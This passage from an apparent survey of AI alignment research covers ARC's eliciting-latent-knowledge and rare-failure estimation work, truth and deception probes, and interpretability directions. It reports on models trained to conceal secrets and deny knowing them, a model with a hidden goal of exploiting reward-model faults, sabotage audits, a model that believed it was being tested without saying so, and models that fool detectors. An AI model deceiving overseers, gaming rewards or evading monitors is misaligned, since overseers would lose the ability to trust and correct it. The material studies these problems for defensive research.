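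### Looking right for the wrong reason

The vault example shows why ARC saw this as work on ELK. In 2021 the researchers had suggested that the two reporters might differ in why their answers are consistent, and warned that this would raise hard philosophical questions. Mechanistic anomaly detection uses a similar idea. On an ordinary day the predicted footage shows a diamond because the diamond is in the vault, but after tampering it shows one because of a fake picture. If researchers had a formal explanation of why the predicted footage shows a diamond on ordinary days, they could check whether it also explains the footage predicted for a new plan. If it didn't, they could reject the plan without using a reporter.

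That would avoid having to choose between the two reporters or match the model's concepts with a person's. However, it requires an exact definition of "the same reason", which ARC hasn't found. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by one ARC researcher speaking only for himself, says that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined conjecture or given serious evidence for it. He couldn't explain how the method would work, and doubted that anyone else at ARC could either. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but the idea is "mostly on the back burner".

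### Estimating rare failures

ARC also studied how to estimate the probability that a model will do something it almost never does. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers who sample the model's behavior today would see nothing wrong.

Hilton's team compared methods for estimating the probability of a rare output from small language models with one to four layers. One method used the models' internals, splitting the scores a model gives to possible next words into simpler parts. Others used only inputs and outputs, sampling inputs likely to produce the rare output and then correcting for that selection. Every method beat plain sampling, but the best methods that didn't use the internals beat the one that did. This counted against ARC's view that explanations based on a model's internals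 have more promise. The team then moved to simpler networks with random weights, where it could work out the theory.

In 2025 ARC made such estimates its main goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* starts from a simple plan for safer training, in which developers build a detector that flags catastrophic outputs, search for inputs that trigger it, and train the model to avoid those outputs. If catastrophic outputs are rare, finding them by sampling takes far too long.

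Understanding a model's structure could greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the chance of a rare event. Suppose the detector flags an output only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds once in a million cases. The chance of a flag is then one in 10^18. Measuring it by sampling would take about 10^18 runs, but someone who knows the structure can measure each condition separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

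ARC's conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that a good enough explanation always lets an estimator do at least as well as sampling. For any error level ε, the estimator may use as much time as 1/ε² runs of the network, and must satisfy:

squared error of the estimate ≤ ε² × variance of the network's output

With ε = 0.01, the estimator may take as long as 10,000 runs of the network, and its typical error must be at most 1 percent of the output's standard deviation. Sampling 10,000 inputs gives the same accuracy. In the full version, the estimator must reach this accuracy on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network, because otherwise the explanation could contain the answer.

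The estimator must also be mechanistic, meaning that it never assumes unexamined cases resemble examined ones. Suppose a network has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and its known structure suggests an average output of 0. The estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an average of 1, but a mechanistic estimator gives 100 ÷ 1,048,576, or about 0.0001, until someone supplies an argument that covers the other inputs.

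This fits the danger ARC has in mind, a model that behaves well whenever someone is watching. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so part of the conjecture still depends on its researchers' judgment. An explanation may be as large as the network and just as hard to read, since only the estimator has to use it.

### What ARC can do so far

The clearest result came in May 2026, in Wu, Lecomte and colleagues' *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) are simple networks in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. Many networks use units that pass on a positive input and turn a negative one into 0. If the input to one such unit follows a standard bell curve, calculus gives an average output of 0.399. Averaging the outputs for 100 random inputs would typically miss that by about 0.06.

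In a whole network, the units' values no longer follow exact bell curves, and they are correlated. The researchers' method therefore passes a summary of these values from layer to layer. The summary starts with the averages and the correlations between pairs of units, and can include corrections for how far the values depart from a bell curve. More corrections give a better estimate but take more computing.

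Wu and colleagues proved that their best method needs less computing than sampling for wide networks of fixed depth and sufficiently small errors, and that the factor saved grows in proportion to the width. In tests on networks 256 units wide, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, it became worse than sampling once the researchers added the finest corrections.

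The method did especially well on rare events. Using as much computation as about 5,700 samples would take, it estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than that many samples could measure, with an error below 30 percent. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The current software does less well when measured by running time, because overhead takes up most of that time.

All these networks were untrained, with random weights. When the researchers used the method to train a small network to copy another, it worked slightly less well than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees weaken once the weights are no longer random. In 2025 ARC also reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer. It has methods for a few other problems involving randomness too, such as estimating how often a random logical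 formula is true.

Trained networks are harder because researchers have to find the structure that training puts into the weights. ARC's 2026 overview admits that the researchers don't fully understand a single nontrivial problem of this type, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody who studies the finished code can efficiently learn anything beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's workings could be hidden in its weights in the same way, no method that starts from the weights alone would succeed in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record the structure as it forms. In principle, if building the explanation took as much computation as training, the total would only double.

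In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano described the plan as two bets. He thought it very likely that every pattern in a computation has a good explanation, but gave less than even odds that finding the explanation for a network is not much harder than training it. Overall, he gave ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives. He thought that if ARC was going to fail, it might well find out within 6 to 12 months.

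### Whether ARC left the question

In 2022, ARC said that the independence problem was central to its approach to ELK. This is credible, because the mathematics was a tool for detecting tampering and the 2021 report had already pointed toward the idea. But the mathematics could still have become a goal in itself.

By 2025 ARC could state its main goal without mentioning honest answers. When it explained that goal, it described a model smart enough to fool the catastrophe detector, but left that problem mostly for later. The vault example was about the same problem, a system that fools whoever judges it. ARC's 2026 overview listed mechanistic anomaly detection, the part closest to ELK, as optional.

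| Part of the 2021 question | ARC's present work | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Get honest answers where people can't check | None on reporters | Postponed |
| Notice footage that looks right for the wrong reason | Mechanistic anomaly detection | Mostly on hold |
| Match the model's concepts with people's | Explanations that only an algorithm reads | Avoided |
| Work for any model that training could produce | Random networks first, trained networks later | Early |
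| Catch a model that turns bad after training | Estimates of rare failures | Working on small random networks |
| Cost little more than ordinary training | Explanations built during training | Planned |

ARC took up its own question in a changed form. If it solved the estimation problem alone, developers could calculate how often a model would produce outputs that a particular detector flags, but they still wouldn't know whether the model had fooled the detector. The change was gradual, beginning with a new tool in 2022 and becoming clear by 2025. The original question remains unsolved, and other researchers have taken it up through probes and experiments on language models.

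ARC seems to have changed direction for practical reasons. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* describes ELK as making philosophical sense but being hard to turn into experiments on existing models. ARC wrote in 2025 that it previously had no benchmark for deciding whether its estimates were good enough, and sampling provides one. The drawback is that a researcher can now make measurable progress for years without learning anything about how to elicit a model's latent knowledge.

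### Who works on heuristic arguments

The 2025 census estimates the effort at 1 to 10 full-time equivalents, and six people wrote ARC's 2026 paper on random networks. ARC adopted the sampling goal in 2025, after Christiano left and before he returned as director. He remained involved in the research and co-wrote the 2026 paper. He expects ARC to grow quickly and wants AI systems to do more of its technical work.

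ARC paid for the 2026 paper partly with a grant from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. ARC's researchers think outside academics could extend the methods to other kinds of network, since each extension is a fairly separate problem. The public contest on random networks is another way to bring in outsiders.

A few people outside ARC have worked on these ideas. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Dunbar and Aaronson on ARC's no-coincidence conjecture, the idea that a pattern too unlikely to arise by chance must have an explanation. Dmitry Vaintrob posted "Steelmanning heuristic arguments" on LessWrong in 2025. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi, formerly of ARC, considers how a search for explanations could determine whether to record separate facts or replace them with a theory. He answers that ordinary training successfully handles the same choice with facts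 such as "apples fall down" and "pears fall down".

Other researchers had already developed simpler versions of the calculation, mostly to find out how uncertainty in a network's input affects its output. In 2022 Fischer and colleagues used one to train small networks on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits. They were not trying to detect deception, and none of the outside work is a second research program with ARC's aim.

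## Work by labs and universities on extracting what models know

By the time ARC postponed the search for a reporter that answers honestly, researchers at universities and AI companies were already looking for representations of truth inside ordinary language models. Each layer of a language model turns the text it processes into a long list of numbers, called activations. Much of this research uses probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations to detect a property such as truth. Someone who wants to know whether a statement is true can then consult the probe instead of the model's answer.

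A probe trained on statements labeled true or false might learn to predict what people believe, which is ARC's problem again.

### A probe trained without answers

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, December 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), the first well-known attempt to extract what models know without using labels. CCS relies on the fact that the answer to a yes-no question can't be both yes and no. The method is now of historical interest. Collin Burns later worked on OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments.

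For each question, the researchers wrote one text that answers "yes" and another that answers "no", and recorded the model's activations for both. They subtracted the average activation of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and did the same for the "no" texts, so that the probe couldn't simply learn which word came last. The probe turns the activations for a text into a probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to make this quantity, averaged over all questions, as small as possible:

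loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first part of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 50 percent would also meet that condition, so the second part penalizes probabilities near 50 percent. If the probe gives the "yes" text 90 percent and the "no" text 20 percent, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.05. If it gives both 50 percent, the loss is 0.25. The final probability of "yes" is the average of p(yes) and 1 − p(no), which is 85 percent in the first case.

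The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so a probe that gets every answer backwards has the same loss as one that gets every answer right. In their tests, Burns and colleagues scored the probe using whichever reading was more accurate.

On ten sets of questions, including movie reviews to classify as positive or negative, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time on average over five models. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias toward one answer, gave 67.2 percent, and a probe trained on the correct answers gave 83.7 percent. Compared with asking directly, CCS was almost 13 points better for one model and 2 points worse for another.

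The more important test for eliciting latent knowledge used misleading prompts. The researchers put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one to encourage the model to continue with wrong answers. This didn't work on most of the models, but it lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The accuracy of CCS on UnifiedQA went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent, so in this one model the activations still held the right answers when the outputs got worse.

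#### The 2023 criticism

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the method's loss does not single out truth, because a probe can satisfy it perfectly by tracking any yes-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give the "yes" text 100 percent and the "no" text 0 percent whenever a question contains the letter k, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both parts of the loss would then be zero. They also proved that for any probe, even an imperfect one, there is another that predicts an arbitrary property and has exactly the same loss.

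The theorems show that such probes can exist but not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each movie review prompt. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 percent, the same as guessing. They trained the probe 50 times from different random starting points, and in many runs it learned to tell the two words apart perfectly.

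Next they replaced the random words with a sentence in which a character named Alice gave an opinion, which was also chosen at random. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, and almost half of the probes still learned her opinion on the topic those views concerned.

This is close to ARC's worry that a reporter would say what a person would believe. Farquhar and colleagues expected that later unsupervised methods would also confuse a model's own knowledge with that of a character it was simulating. They cite an analysis showing that a standard statistical method, which finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most, did about 97 to 98 percent as well as CCS. Most of the original success therefore came from comparing paired texts, and little from the logical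 rule.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) partly fixes this by grouping similar activations and normalizing each group separately, so that distracting features stand out less. This helps when the distraction is random words in the prompt, but it doesn't distinguish what a model knows from the beliefs it attributes to a character.

### EleutherAI's models with a known lie

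EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group, credits Christiano and colleagues with identifying the problem, and its project began by building on CCS. Its main contribution was a set of models whose errors researchers could switch on and off. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes 96 of these, made by training eight models on each of 12 sets of questions. Each answered correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and made systematic errors when it mentioned Bob.

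Bob's errors follow rules. When checking addition, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 12 + 13 = 35. He places a city in the Northern Hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, so he includes Sydney and excludes New York.

In the most demanding test, probes were trained on the easiest quarter of the questions, in prompts that mentioned Alice, and then applied to the hardest quarter, in prompts that mentioned Bob. This matches ARC's setting, in which people can label only the easy cases.

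Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. On the hard questions, a probe trained to match Bob's answers reached 0.53, and one trained on correct answers with Alice reached 0.87. The best probe in the demanding test reached 0.79, recovering 75 percent of the gap between those two scores. In an easier test, where only the name in the prompt changed, it recovered 89 percent.

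| Probe | Gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|
| Trained on labeled pairs of "yes" and "no" texts (best method) | 75% |
| CCS, trained on Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS, trained on all questions | 15% |

The last row is a problem for CCS. The method was attractive because it needs no labels, so it could learn from questions that nobody can answer. When Mallen and colleagues trained it on such questions, it performed much worse.

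The layer also mattered. Probes on the middle layers tended to match the truth, while probes on the last layers were more likely to match the answer the model was about to give. This is hopeful because it means these models computed the right answer before giving the wrong one, but anyone using such a probe has to choose the layer well.

EleutherAI also tried a simple form of mechanistic anomaly detection, the idea ARC later mostly put on hold. The researchers recorded the typical pattern of probe outputs across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new case differed from it. The best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95, without having seen any examples of Bob.

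These are strong results in a favorable setting. Each model had to produce the right answers whenever Alice's name appeared, so training favored keeping them easy to find. Bob's errors also weren't chosen to fool anyone. In the same year, researchers at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, built tests closer to ARC's vault example, in which a method has to detect when measurements of an outcome are wrong. Their methods beat simple baselines on most of those tests but fell short of the best possible score.

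### Models trained to keep a secret

In 2025, researchers began training test models to conceal what they knew. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One gave advice suited to a woman, for example, but said it had no information about the user's gender. Another gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. A third followed an encoded instruction in its prompt but refused to reveal it.

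The researchers first checked that the models used their secrets. On separate tasks that required the secret, the models did about as well as copies that hadn't been trained on it but had it written in the prompt. A smaller language model, acting as an auditor, then tried to guess each secret. In the baseline condition it saw only a question and the model's reply, and in the others it also received the output of one elicitation technique.

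- **Techniques that use only inputs and outputs** did best when the auditor asked about the secret directly. Getting the model to continue a text in which the secret would naturally come next led to the right guess over 90 percent of the time for the gender and encoded-instruction models.
- **Techniques that read activations** beat the baseline in both of those settings, but by less. One of them shows which words a middle layer is already pointing toward.

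Neither kind of tool helped much with direct questions to the secret-word model. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse such a question without using its secret, which leaves the tools little to find. They also ran the activation tools on copies of the models that had never learned the secrets. The tools gave the auditor no help there, apart from a small signal with the encoded instruction, so the useful information came from the secret training.

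The same researchers had already tested a secret-word model in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), and both kinds of technique worked. A draft of the later paper had unrealistically good results for the activation tools because the gender and secret-word models had trained on such a narrow set of conversations that their activations were always biased toward the secret. The advantage disappeared when the researchers added at least ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data. So the way researchers build a test model can determine which method looks best.

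Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a patient questioner might extract these secrets in a longer conversation. This makes it hard to show that special tools are necessary. Each secret came from a single short round of training, and a secret that formed gradually in ordinary training might be spread more widely through the network.

### Hidden objectives and deception

Samuel Marks, a senior author on the secret-knowledge study and a prizewinner in ARC's 2022 contest, also led a 2025 Anthropic study of a model with a hidden goal. The researchers trained the model to exploit known faults in the systems that score AI answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams, who weren't told the goal, to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that could examine its internals and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which had access to neither,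 failed.

This result is useful evidence for people who decide how much access outside auditors should get. It is weaker evidence for the value of reading activations, because the successful teams could also search the training data. In January 2026 Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described a test of whether its pre-release audits would catch models trained to sabotage the company. It concluded that the audits can catch an overt saboteur, but this doesn't show whether they can catch a careful one.

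Researchers can also use probes to look for deception in general, without knowing what the model is hiding. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a probe on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B while it followed instructions to be honest or dishonest about simple facts. They then tested the probe on more realistic cases, including one in which the model conceals insider trading. Its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1 percent of ordinary conversations, it caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive answers.

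The researchers still judged this insufficient as a robust defense. One reason is false alarms. If a company's model gave a hypothetical million answers, 100 of them deceptive, the probe would catch about 97 of those but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. A company could use the probe to choose cases for closer inspection, but not as proof of deception.

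### Getting the model itself to tell the truth

Two other lines of work try to change a model's answers instead of reading its activations. The first, unsupervised elicitation, continues the aim of CCS. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, including Burns and Jan Leike, had a model search for a set of labels in which each label is easy to predict from all the others, then trained the model on those labels without any answers from people. On tasks such as checking mathematical solutions and spotting common misconceptions, this worked as well as training on correct labels. When guessing an author's gender from a blog post, the model reached about 80 percent accuracy, compared with 60 percent for people.

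However, the method works only for concepts that already stand out to the model. If a researcher privately prefers poems about the sun, it cannot discover that "good" should mean poems about the sun. Farquhar and colleagues had made much the same criticism of CCS, which finds whatever is most prominent.

A second line of work trains models directly for honesty. In December 2025 OpenAI described training a model to write a confession after each answer, stating whether it had followed its instructions. Training rewarded the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault did not lower the answer's score. In tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke its instructions and then failed to admit it in about 4 percent of cases. But the grader has to be able to tell whether a confession is honest, so the method provides no training signal where people can't check.

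*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explicitly starts from ARC's two reporters. The model learns from answers judged under oversight of varying quality, with the quality stated each time. After training, developers ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator, hoping it will use knowledge that no real evaluator had. ARC's counterexample of the tireless watcher also applies here, since the imagined evaluator may still miss things no person would notice.

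*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report on what the model was doing. This persona can draw on the same internal states that produced the answer, while an outside probe has access only to the activations it receives.

### Turning activations into text

Probes answer one question at a time, and someone has to think of the question first. Several groups have therefore trained language models to describe activations in words. The most developed version comes from Anthropic, where Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, began with two copies of the model they wanted to understand:

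1. One copy reads an activation and writes a short description of it.
2. The other copy reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training rewards both when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

A description can help rebuild the activation only if it carries information about it. The training doesn't reward descriptions for being readable or true, but the researchers found that they read as plausible and became more informative as training went on. For example, the descriptions included a user's likely occupation when the conversation gave clues to it.

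Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods. They also ran a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than the baselines and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

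ARC objected to rewarding a reporter for useful answers because the reporter could hide a code in them. The same objection applies here, because a description can help to rebuild an activation without meaning what a person takes it to mean. Anthropic's checks with other methods are a reasonable answer to this objection for the cases it checked.

Tools that need less compute read out single concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that shows which concepts a model represents at its middle layers and finds the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions. *MechELK* (2026) uses the name of ARC's problem for a three-stage method that locates features carrying a fact, checks whether the model relies on them, and then extracts the fact. It reports success in 78.3 percent of cases where the model's own answer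 was wrong or evasive, but that figure also depends on questions with known answers.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team had turned from trying to fully explain neural networks to work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so overseers may catch less by reading what a model writes. Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

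### Whether anyone can tell that a detector works

The most serious criticism of this research came in 2025, when Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that measuring how well a deception detector works requires examples that are certainly deceptive or certainly honest, and that researchers don't have enough of them.

Deception is hard to label because it depends on what a model believes and intends. Suppose a model plays an office assistant in a simulated company and leaves a bad sales figure out of its report. It may be trying to mislead the reader, but it may also have overlooked the figure or be continuing a story in which an assistant would naturally leave it out. A researcher who labels the case "deceptive" is guessing, and a detector that agrees with the label may have learned only to recognize that kind of story. Researchers can get clean labels by telling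 a model to lie, but a lie told on request may look different inside the network from one the model tells for its own ends.

Cywiński and colleagues train a model to hold a secret they chose, then confirm that it uses the secret. This gives them a known answer to check extraction methods against, but the secret is artificial. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for independent evidence that a reading of a model's activations is right. The model's behavior is the best such evidence, because another tool that reads activations may miss the same things.

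Mallen and colleagues argue that a detector can be useful without being better than other sources of information, as long as it makes different mistakes. If people miss 10 percent of a model's false answers, and a probe independently misses 10 percent, only 1 percent get past both. This is a good argument for using probes now, but nobody can check whether the mistakes are independent when the right answers are unknown.

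Smith, Chughtai and Nanda considered workarounds like these and found them valuable but insufficient on their own. The UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) takes a similar view of the wider field, calling the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques poorly understood. A high score on today's tests is therefore weak evidence about a model that hides something nobody planted, though the criticism doesn't show that the detectors fail.

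### How far this is from ARC's question

| What ARC asked for | Closest test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answers where people can't check | EleutherAI's hard questions | The researchers knew the answers |
| A reporter that doesn't copy people's beliefs | DeepMind's experiments with Alice | The probes did copy her |
| A warning when an answer looks right for the wrong reason | EleutherAI's anomaly detector | The models had only two, clearly marked, ways of answering |
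| A method for any model training could produce | None | Experiments cover only existing models |

Nearly all the hidden facts in these tests are things people can check and have words for, such as a sum or a user's gender. ARC's hardest cases involved things people had never thought of. The test models also hid facts only because researchers had trained them to refuse or give wrong answers, but ARC feared that training itself could produce a reporter that looked honest in every case people could judge.

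Defenders of the experiments can argue that, despite ARC's fears, probes may keep working because language models learn from human writing, so their ideas of truth may stay close to people's. Mallen and colleagues offer some support for this, since their probes recovered a larger share of the gap in more capable models. But their largest model was very small by 2026 standards. The trend might continue, but ARC's standard was meant for the possibility that it doesn't.

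#### Approaches that would not need an answer

Some researchers hope to avoid the problem. Those working on AI control assume that a model may be working against its developers, and look for rules that let the developers use its output safely without knowing what it believes. Arb Research notes that guaranteed-safe AI, the work on mathematical guarantees that ARIA funds, does not require a solution to ELK.

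Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes a "Scientist AI", a system without goals of its own, built to explain the world and to say how uncertain its explanations are. Developers could use it for research, or to check actions that a less trusted AI agent proposes. If the system were honest by design, no one would need to extract what it knows, but its builders would still have to make sure that its statements mean what people take them to mean, which was the difficulty with ARC's reporter. The 2025 census lists only two outputs for the idea and estimates that the equivalent of 1 to 10 full-time people work on it.

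### Verdict

For the year to November 30, 2025, Arb Research lists nine outputs under "extracting latent knowledge" and estimates that 20 to 40 full-time equivalents worked on it. It lists lie and deception detectors separately, with 11 outputs and 10 to 50 full-time equivalents, though some people probably worked on both. By these estimates, more people worked on extracting what models know outside ARC than worked on heuristic arguments.

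The link to ARC is unusually well documented. EleutherAI took up ARC's problem under the same name, and researchers still use ARC's two reporters to frame new methods. Two entrants in the 2022 contest became prominent in the later work. Marks did so at Anthropic, and Vikrant Varma co-wrote the criticism of CCS at Google DeepMind.

Others have taken up ELK in changed form. Even if their work succeeded completely, developers could detect lies and recover hidden facts only in models like those they had tested, and would still lack a training method that guarantees honest answers from any model. The census's "worst case" label for the entry describes the ambition better than the experiments, which are average-case. Visible work on the worst-case reporter is dormant at ARC and elsewhere, and the original question remains unsolved.

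## Why some abandoned directions were taken up and others were not

More people outside ARC now work on extracting what models know than on any single MIRI problem. Task decomposition is routine in commercial AI, though mostly without the checking that Ought wanted. Five explanations could account for these differences:

- People could try the question cheaply on existing language models.
- The work also made models more capable or useful.
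- Former staff carried it on.
- A funder asked for it.
- Academics could publish it.

Three cases are too few to distinguish between five explanations, especially since several can be true of the same direction. Two more departures help, both concerning mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a network's internal parts produce its behavior.

### Apollo Research and parameter decomposition

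Apollo Research started in mid-2023 and mainly tests AI models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that their developers don't share. Lee Sharkey, one of its founders, led a separate interpretability team. According to Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024), that team had spent six months on a way of splitting a network's weights into simple components:

weights = component 1 + component 2 + … + a small remainder

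For any one input, deleting all but a few of the components should leave the network's output unchanged. In a tiny network that completes sentences in English and French, for example, the method might find one component that researchers can delete whenever the text is English and another that they can delete whenever it is French.

Apollo complained that most interpretability research followed the big AI companies. It wanted to become an independent center for improving and criticizing the methods, and was looking for a large funder. On average, it had about nine months of funding in reserve, and its leaders spent much of their time raising more.

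Within six months Sharkey had moved from Apollo to Goodfire, an interpretability company. Filan (2025) introduced him as a Goodfire researcher who had recently left Apollo in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, dated June 3, 2025. The same month, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) listed Goodfire as their employer in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* but noted that they had done most of the work at Apollo. The paper is therefore little evidence of whether the direction survived.

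On May 5, 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues published better evidence in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which applied the idea to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Their earlier method deleted random combinations of the components that seemed unnecessary. The new one is a harder test because it searches for the combinations whose deletion would do the most damage. They also used what they found to change by hand how the model predicts emoticons. The model is tiny compared with commercial ones.

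Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes work on scheming, monitoring and governance, but does not describe an interpretability team. Public documents don't make clear whether Apollo dropped interpretability or the researchers left first. Either way, the same people continued to work on the same question. Other researchers have applied the 2025 method to one layer of the older model GPT-2. Sharkey and Bushnaq also mentor newcomers through MATS, a training program for safety researchers, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*.

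### Redwood Research and causal scrubbing

Redwood Research began working on interpretability in late 2021 and had moved away from it by 2023. Two of its leaders, Shlegeris and Greenblatt, explain why it changed direction in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*.

Interpretability researchers often explain a behavior by claiming that certain parts of a network do certain jobs. Redwood wanted a number for how good such an explanation is. Its technical report *Causal scrubbing* describes a general test, which works roughly as follows:

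1. Write down which parts of the network matter for the behavior and what each part responds to.
2. Work out what could change inside the network without affecting the behavior, if the explanation were right.
3. Replace those activations with others that the explanation treats as equivalent.
4. Measure how much worse the network does.

Suppose someone claims that a model chooses between "is" and "was" only by checking whether the sentence mentions a past year. To test this, researchers could run the model on a sentence about 1995 and replace its activations with those from any other sentence that mentions a past year. If the model's choices get much worse, it was using something else as well.

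Redwood applied the test to explanations that people had proposed over the years, and they scored poorly. Greenblatt had meanwhile been studying how models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was". He found many small rules that corrected one another and were hard to write down. Most of this work was never published. In December 2022, alone during a week's break in a training course, Shlegeris thought through whether interpretability deserved so much of Redwood's effort and became far more pessimistic.

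In the first half of 2023, Redwood looked for problems where reading a model's internals would work better than studying its behavior. One project tried to detect hidden triggers in running models, and simple methods did better than elaborate ones that drew partly on causal scrubbing. Shlegeris now thinks Redwood should not have done interpretability at all. Redwood's main subject became AI control, and Arb Research lists it first under that entry in the 2025 census.

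The people who developed causal scrubbing moved to different organizations. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues listed Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill at Apollo and Adrià Garriga-Alonso at FAR AI, another safety nonprofit. Goldowsky-Dill went on to build Apollo's deception probe. Ansh Radhakrishnan went to Anthropic and led its study of splitting questions among copies of a model.

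The standard behind causal scrubbing survived better than the procedure. Like Redwood, Bushnaq and colleagues test a claim about what matters by changing everything else, but they use the test to find the parts, while Redwood used it to check parts that someone had already proposed. "Taken up in changed form" therefore fits better than "continued", though the resemblance doesn't prove that one idea came from the other.

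### How the explanations do

| | Factored cognition | Agent foundations | Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) | Parameter decomposition | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap to try on existing models | Yes, once models could replace people | Mostly no | Yes, except the worst case | On small models | Yes |
| Made models more capable or useful | Yes | No | Little | Investors expect it to | No |
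| Former staff carried it on | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| A funder asked for it | Only for debate | From 2025 | No visible request | No visible request | No visible request |
| Academics could publish it | Yes | Some problems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verdict | Partly taken up | Varies by problem | Taken up in changed form | Continued | Taken up in changed form |

One explanation is that people took up the directions that were easy to try. That would explain why ELK had many successors, why work on factored cognition surged once language models improved, and why few people work on agent foundations. Ought had to recruit people for its factored cognition experiments, while Anthropic could test the idea on models alone. It would also explain why, within ELK, many people train probes and nobody visibly works on the worst-case reporter.

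How easy a direction is to test is a better predictor of whether it spreads than of whether it survives. Agent foundations has kept going for years with hardly any experiments, while causal scrubbing was easy to try, so Redwood quickly learned that the existing explanations were bad. Easy trials can end a direction as well as spread it, and they also attract people who already have a harder goal. In December 2025, Nanda described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* how his team at Google DeepMind had moved from reverse-engineering networks to tasks it can test on today's models. Greenblatt worries that the safety community has many modest projects of this kind and too few new ambitious ones.

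**Usefulness.** The idea that companies mainly continue work that makes models better explains why factored cognition did best, but not why agent foundations survived. It also explains why companies adopted step scores and teams of agents but not MONA, which is closer to Ought's purpose and can make a system weaker.

A research direction can survive without commercial use. Agent foundations offers companies nothing they can sell, and people still work on it. Parameter decomposition is a mixed case. Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, which suggests that investors expect interpretability to be profitable, but they invested in the whole company and probably not in this method specifically. Commercial usefulness may better explain why organizations left a direction than why others took it up. Ought left its experiments to work on Elicit, and Apollo now sells Watcher,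 a tool that blocks harmful actions by coding agents.

When a direction continued with its original question intact, former staff were usually involved. Demski still works on tiling, Sharkey's group took parameter decomposition with it, and Jan Leike announced that he would continue OpenAI's Superalignment program at Anthropic. When outsiders took over a direction, as with ELK, the question changed. Part of this pattern is true almost by definition, because people who keep their research interests keep asking the same question.

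Redwood's researchers mostly stayed in AI safety but moved to different employers and subjects. Ought's staff stayed together, but at a company with a different purpose. Goodfire hired several people who already worked together and paid them to continue their work, which is a rare combination.

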